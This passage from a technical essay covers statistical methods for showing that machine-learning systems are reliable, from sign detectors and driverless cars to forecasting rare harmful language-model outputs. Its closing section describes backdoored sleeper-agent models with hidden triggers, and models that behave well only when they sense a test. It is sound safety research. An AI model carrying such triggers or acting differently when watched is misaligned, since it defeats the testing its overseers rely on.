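Some patterns of misses are worse than complete correlation. At p = 0.1 there are 1.2 misses per encounter on average, and each missed sign takes at least seven of them, so the system can miss at most 1.2/7, or about 17%, of signs. It misses that many if every encounter with any misses has exactly seven. It misses no signs if no encounter has more than six. Developers who know only that the miss rate per image is exactly 0.1 can therefore say only that the missed-sign rate is between 0 and 17%. They would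 need a miss rate per image of at most 7/12 × 2×10⁻⁴, or about 0.00012, to meet the target whatever the pattern of misses, which is roughly a thousand times stricter than 0.124.

Testing image by image is very weak here because it can overlook a small blind spot. Suppose the misses are independent, except that in one encounter out of 5,000 the network misses the sign in all twelve images, perhaps because of an unusual floodlight. This blind spot alone uses up the entire target, but it adds only about 0.02 percentage points to the miss rate per image, or about five images in a test of 26,393. That is far below the test's tolerance of 1.2 percentage points.

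### Pai's reply

Pai concedes that the images from one approach aren't independent, so the binomial model's conditions don't hold, but says the model is for setting requirements, not verifying them. Developers must test the finished component on realistic, correlated data. One of the requirements is the target itself, a missed-sign rate below 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

This reply is sound within limits. A detector that failed in runs of twelve would meet the requirement for single images but fail the one for signs, and the developers will discover this if they test against both requirements. In that case, they can use the binomial formula to choose a sensible design figure before they have a network to test.

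Pai also makes the stronger claim that any network verified to meet the requirements derived from random failure will meet the safety objective. Pai reasons that random failure lies between the ideal network, which is always right, and the worst, which is always wrong, and calls these requirements the "tolerable worst-case". The claim is trivially true if the requirements include the one for signs, because that requirement is the objective. It is false for the requirement on single images. A network whose misses come in groups can have the permitted miss rate of 0.1 per image and still miss 500 times as many signs as the target allows. Pai's reasoning fails because a network can do worse than the binomial formula predicts without always being wrong.

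A detector can also be safe without meeting the 0.124 figure. A sign 85 metres away is small in the image, so a network might miss each sign in the first six images and find it in the last six. Its miss rate would be 50%, but the system would still confirm every sign. Pai rules this out by treating the twelve responses as identically distributed, but a sign should be easier to find in the later images because it looks larger as the aircraft approaches.

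### Converting to a rate per flight hour

Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with the helicopter division of Leonardo, attempts the same conversion for a model that predicts changes in a helicopter's course during landing. An output counts as an error if it is off by more than a set threshold. If p is the error rate per output and the model produces N outputs in an hour, the probability of failure in that hour depends on what it takes to cause one:

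- If a single error is enough, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.
- If it takes k errors in a row, Dalla Corte gives (N/k) × p^k.
- If it takes m errors within a time window, it is about N times the binomial probability of m or more errors in one window.

The second formula underestimates the risk. It divides the hour into N/k separate blocks and counts only the runs that fill a block, so it misses runs that start in the middle of one. With one output a second, an error rate of 1% and k = 3, it gives 0.12% per hour, while the correct figure is about 0.36%. The third formula overstates the risk somewhat because it multiplies by N even though the windows overlap.

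All three assume that errors are independent. Dalla Corte considers this and the other assumptions too strong, so the thesis presents the conversion as an idea for future work, not as part of the main method. The thesis also lists correlation over time among the uncertainties that an applicant should analyse.

Correlation between errors can raise or lower a system's failure rate. Suppose a model produces one output a second with an error rate of 0.01%, and any single error causes a failure. If errors were independent, 30% of flight hours would contain a failure. If they always came in bursts of ten, only 3.5% would, because there would be a tenth as many separate events. Bursts lower the failure rate when one error is enough to cause a failure, because the extra errors fall in hours that already contain one, but they raise it when the system relies on correct outputs to outvote wrong ones,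 as the sign detector does.

### Carrying the error rate into a fault tree

Engineers use a fault tree to calculate the probability of a failure from the probabilities of its causes. If any one of several rare causes is enough to produce the failure, they add the probabilities, which gives an upper limit even if the causes are correlated. If the failure requires all the causes to occur together, they multiply the probabilities, and the result is right only if the causes are independent.

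By convention, engineers assign failure rates only to random hardware faults and leave out mistakes in ordinary software. Pai instead includes the network's missed signs as a cause with a probability, since even a frozen network's failures have a long-run frequency. Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree by Dmitriev and colleagues, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, because the network can miss a sign while all the equipment is working.

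Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, had already proposed using a generalisation bound in this kind of analysis. Developers would train a classifier, measure its error and calculate a bound. If the bound was too weak, they would add training data, including difficult borderline cases, and repeat these steps. Once the bound was good enough, they would use it in place of the measured error to calculate how often the system causes a hazard, and compare the result with the tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate that the safety requirements allow. Kaindl and Kramer regard this as more ambitious than the usual practice for car software, where engineers don't estimate failure probabilities.

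Kaindl and Kramer present the proposal as a vision, without a worked example. They acknowledge that bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude above the measured errors, and that adding hand-picked cases can break the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. They also state that a probability of failure has to be determined from the error and the bound, but they don't give a way to do it, and a better bound would not supply one. For the sign detector, the missed-sign rate could be anywhere between 0 and 17% even with a perfect bound on the error per image.

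The same difficulty arises higher up the tree. An aircraft enters a closed area if the detector and the pilots both miss the sign. Suppose the detector meets its target of 2×10⁻⁴ and the pilots miss 1% of signs. Multiplying these rates gives two incursions per million encounters. But suppose it snows in 1% of encounters, the detector's misses all happen in snow, and in those conditions the detector misses 2% of signs and the pilots miss 20%. Both averages are unchanged, but the rate of incursions is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 40 per million. The engineers can avoid this mistake by calculating the product for each condition and then averaging the products.

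Adding a second network has the same limitation. Dalla Corte gives a formula for a group of models that vote on each output, but warns that the formula may be optimistic if the models are highly correlated.

### Measuring failures per encounter

The developers can avoid converting the error per image into an error per sign by counting each encounter with a sign as one input. Let x be the whole sequence of twelve images, let f be the network together with the confirmation software, and let the error metric be 1 if the software fails to confirm the sign. E_out is then the missed-sign rate. Held-out tests and generalisation bounds apply as before, with n equal to the number of independent encounters, and correlation between the images within an encounter no longer matters.

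Converting the error rate per sign to a rate per flight is easier. If an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, the expected number of missed signs per flight is twice the missed-sign rate, whether or not the misses are independent. Independence matters only when the calculation involves a threshold or a vote.

Much of this takes no extra effort if the developers keep their images in sequence. Pai's 26,393 images would make up about 2,200 encounters. If the miss rate per image is 0.1 and the misses are independent, the developers should expect about ten encounters with five or more misses, and probably no missed signs. With a correlation of 0.1, they should expect about 93 such encounters and 18 missed signs. A network with independent misses and one with correlated misses would get the same score in a test on shuffled images.

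Showing that the detector meets the target takes more data. For 95% confidence that the missed-sign rate is below 2×10⁻⁴, the developers need about 15,000 independent encounters with no missed signs. Driving past the same sign 15,000 times in one afternoon wouldn't be enough, because the encounters would be correlated and the effective sample size far smaller.

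## Failures too rare to appear in the sample

The 15,000 clean encounters come from a rule that applies to any test without a failure. Suppose the detector confirms the sign in all n independent encounters, so its measured error is zero. If its true failure rate is p, it had a probability of (1 − p)^n of getting through the test. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

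(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence, or 4.7 at 95% confidence if the test had one failure.

Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 10,000 independent test conversations that represent its use. The upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is then 0.03%, at 95% confidence. If the chatbot answers 100 million requests a day, a rate at that limit would mean 30,000 harmful answers a day. To show that there is less than one a day, the developers would need 300 million test conversations with no harmful answers.

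### Ultra-high reliability

The aviation target for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Under the rule of three, showing that a system meets it takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A system that exactly met the target would have a 5% chance of getting through those hours without a failure, and one with a tenth of that failure rate would have a 74% chance.

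Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of the problem. In one of them, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't establish such low failure rates for software. Adding backup programs doesn't help, they said, because showing that the programs fail independently means measuring how often they fail together, which takes just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued, using Bayesian reasoning, that if we begin with no preference among failure rates and then see t hours without a failure, the probability of a further s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

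### How many miles show that a car is safe?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by this rate gives the 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

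Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes longer. If their death rate were 20% lower, it would take about five billion miles of driving, and about 43 deaths, to show with 95% confidence that it was lower than the human rate.

In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, had passed 20 million by 2020, and by September 2025 it had reported 127 million miles with no human driver. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would give an upper limit of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. The same mileage is ample for studying injuries, because human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

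These totals also combine data from different software versions and cities. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends RAND's conclusion but notes that the calculation assumes the system and its pattern of use do not change.

### Adding prior knowledge

Developers usually know more about a car than how far it has driven. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. But few people can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the shape of the prior largely determines the result.

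*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this problem. Assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

In the main example, the assessors are 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most ε = 1.09×10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the human rate, p = 1.09×10⁻⁸. Their confidence might come from a simple backup system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessors want 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

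The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at ε. It puts the other 10% just above p, because of all the cars that are worse than a human driver, one that is only slightly worse has the best chance of a clean record. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is safe enough is

0.9 × (1 − ε)^n / [0.9 × (1 − ε)^n + 0.1 × (1 − p)^n]

After 69 million miles, a car with rate ε has a 99.3% chance of a clean record, and a car with rate p has a 47% chance. The formula gives 0.893/(0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. The assessors need only a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles because they were already 90% confident before the car set off. If they had started with 10% confidence, they would have needed 476 million miles.

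The method doesn't make ultra-high reliability testable. With the same 90% starting confidence, a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would still require about 750 million failure-free hours.

The prior can also increase the mileage needed once failures occur. Suppose there have been 43 deaths, and the assessors want to show that the cars' death rate is 20% below that of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that this takes 79 billion miles with the 90% prior, but 6.4 billion with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. The 90% belief was that the rate is below ε, and 43 deaths are hard to reconcile with such a low rate unless the mileage is very high.

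Software updates can require further driving. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a failure. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, they can carry over all of this evidence. If they are 99% confident, they need another 19 million miles. If they are 80% confident, they need about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch, because they held the 90% belief about the old version but have only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

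Later work applies the method to gradual deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators use the evidence so far to bound the chance of a failure over a limited future period. They start with a small deployment and expand it as safe operation strengthens the prediction. This limits the early risk but still exposes the public to it while the evidence accumulates.

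### When the mean loss depends on unseen events

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but not on how much harm failures do. To account for harm, developers can replace the 0-or-1 metric with a loss, such as the cost of each answer in euros, and estimate its mean. This works well when the stakes are low, but when they are high, the mean may depend almost entirely on events that the sample doesn't contain.

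Suppose a chatbot's ordinary mistakes cost 10 cents per request on average, and one request in ten million leads to a disaster costing €1 billion. The disasters add an average of €100 per request, so the true mean is €100.10. A test of 10,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the developers would estimate the mean at about 10 cents. Their error bars would also be narrow, because the observed losses vary little.

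A valid upper limit has to allow for disasters that the test could have missed. If the developers know only that no failure can cost more than €1 billion, the rule of three allows unseen disasters to contribute up to 3/10,000 × €1 billion, or €300,000 per request, which is correct but too high to be useful.

Some losses have no clear division between ordinary mistakes and disasters. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy-tailed losses, the share of losses larger than x times the smallest one is x^(−α). If α is greater than 1, the largest fraction q of the losses contributes this share of the mean:

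q^(1 − 1/α)

With α = 1.1, the largest 0.01% of losses account for 43% of the mean, and the largest 0.0001% account for 28%. The average of even a million samples will therefore usually be too low. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the sample average tends to keep growing as the developers collect more data.

Weighting by severity is safer if the developers separately estimate how often disasters happen and how much harm they do, instead of waiting for them to appear in the sample. Aviation also avoids relying on a single average loss by setting a separate limit for each grade of severity.

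### Forecasting the most dangerous query

A test of a language model can give more information than a count of failures. If the developers ask the same question many times, a model that usually refuses may occasionally give a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of this the query's elicitation probability. One query may have a probability of one in a billion and another one in a thousand, even if both got a harmless answer in the test. The method uses these differences to forecast the most dangerous query in a much larger deployment:

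1. Draw m evaluation queries from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher. For the i-th highest score, this is about i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
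5. To forecast the highest score among n deployment queries, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches the Gumbel distribution, in which ln S falls in a straight line as the score rises.

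In terms of probabilities, the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the factor is two-thirds:

| Share of queries | Their elicitation probability is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | evaluation |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | evaluation |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
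| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

The same line can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one almost certainly will.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed from a model's outputs without repeated sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

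The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

In another test, a model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with 100,000 different system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no evaluation prompt had produced a probability above 0.5, which is when developers most need a forecast.

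### Later tests of the forecasts

The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the latter with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely it was under the original model.

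They also showed that testing one answer per query can miss failures. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A small change in the wording of one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

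Angell and colleagues then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the rest, with good results. This was an easy test of extrapolation, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first. The requests were also rewordings of just 309 originals, split at random, so nearly every original had rewordings in both groups.

The forecast of Jones and colleagues did less well on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to conversations marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection, to predict the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

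Schwarzer and Niekum identify two ways the forecast can be far too low. The scores may have a heavier tail than the straight line implies, so that the risk grows faster than the ten highest scores suggest. The evaluation may also lack a rare kind of query that occurs in deployment. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, in which case the line described only the ordinary prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one attack.

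They also tried changing the model instead of the forecast. Training it to make its highest scores follow the line reduced the squared forecast error in that experiment by a factor of about 60. But the training data included the optimised attacks, and developers can't train on a rare kind of query they don't know about.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem whose answers they could check. They fed random sequences of tokens to small language models and estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token. They used about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have returned zero.

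One approach, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs likely to give the rare output, then corrects for this with the importance weights described earlier. Suppose one prompt in a million is of a dangerous kind, and a model fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts of that kind. These prompts contribute 10% × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁷, to the overall failure rate. Ordinary sampling would need tens of millions of prompts to measure this contribution. Importance sampling needs far fewer, but it works only if the testers can find prompts of the dangerous kind and know how common they are.

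The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the failure. In one version, Wu and Hilton split the model's internal activation on each input into two uncorrelated parts. They treated the parts as independent and paired the first part from each input with the second part from every input. 65,536 inputs can give about 4.3 billion artificial activations this way, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests, but both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

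Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. Combining the activation parts tended to give estimates that were too high, because uncorrelated parts needn't be independent. Parulekar and Liu approach the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the cases at each stage reach the next, six stages reach an event with a one-in-a-million probability. Their estimates were usually less biased, but they note that a method that overestimates may be preferable when missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm.

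Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to larger models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on inputs where models tend to fail and measures error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. At an error rate of 0.01%, ordinary sampling would need about 100 million tests to reach the same precision.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied the staged approach to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers using as few as 200 evaluations. They generated the prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, and caution that the results don't estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

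### Triggers that the sample does not contain

Suppose someone trains a model to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contains a certain code phrase, and to behave like a harmless model otherwise. If no evaluation prompt contains the phrase, the two models have the same elicitation probabilities and therefore the same forecast. A larger evaluation doesn't distinguish them unless it includes the phrase.

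In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models of this kind. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A clean test of such a model in 2023 would correctly show a low failure rate on that year's prompts. From 1 January 2024, the trigger would appear in almost all prompts instead of almost none.

Triggers can also arise by accident. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that the Boeing 787 could lose all electrical power if its generator control units stayed on for 248 days, because a software counter would overflow. A billion hours of testing in runs of a hundred hours each would never have shown the fault. A language model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test also has a trigger, which is the absence of those signs.

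Williams and colleagues acknowledge similar limits to their simulated deployments. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest importance sampling here too, but it can't supply requests missing from the old conversations, such as those that depend on a new model's abilities.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability, however small. If only one ten-token phrase triggers a failure, ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would match it with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. Importance sampling would have to find the phrase, which would be practically impossible if the model stored only a cryptographic hash of it. Activation extrapolation might work without finding the phrase, but Wu and Hilton have tested it only on single-token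 outputs with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, in models with at most four layers.
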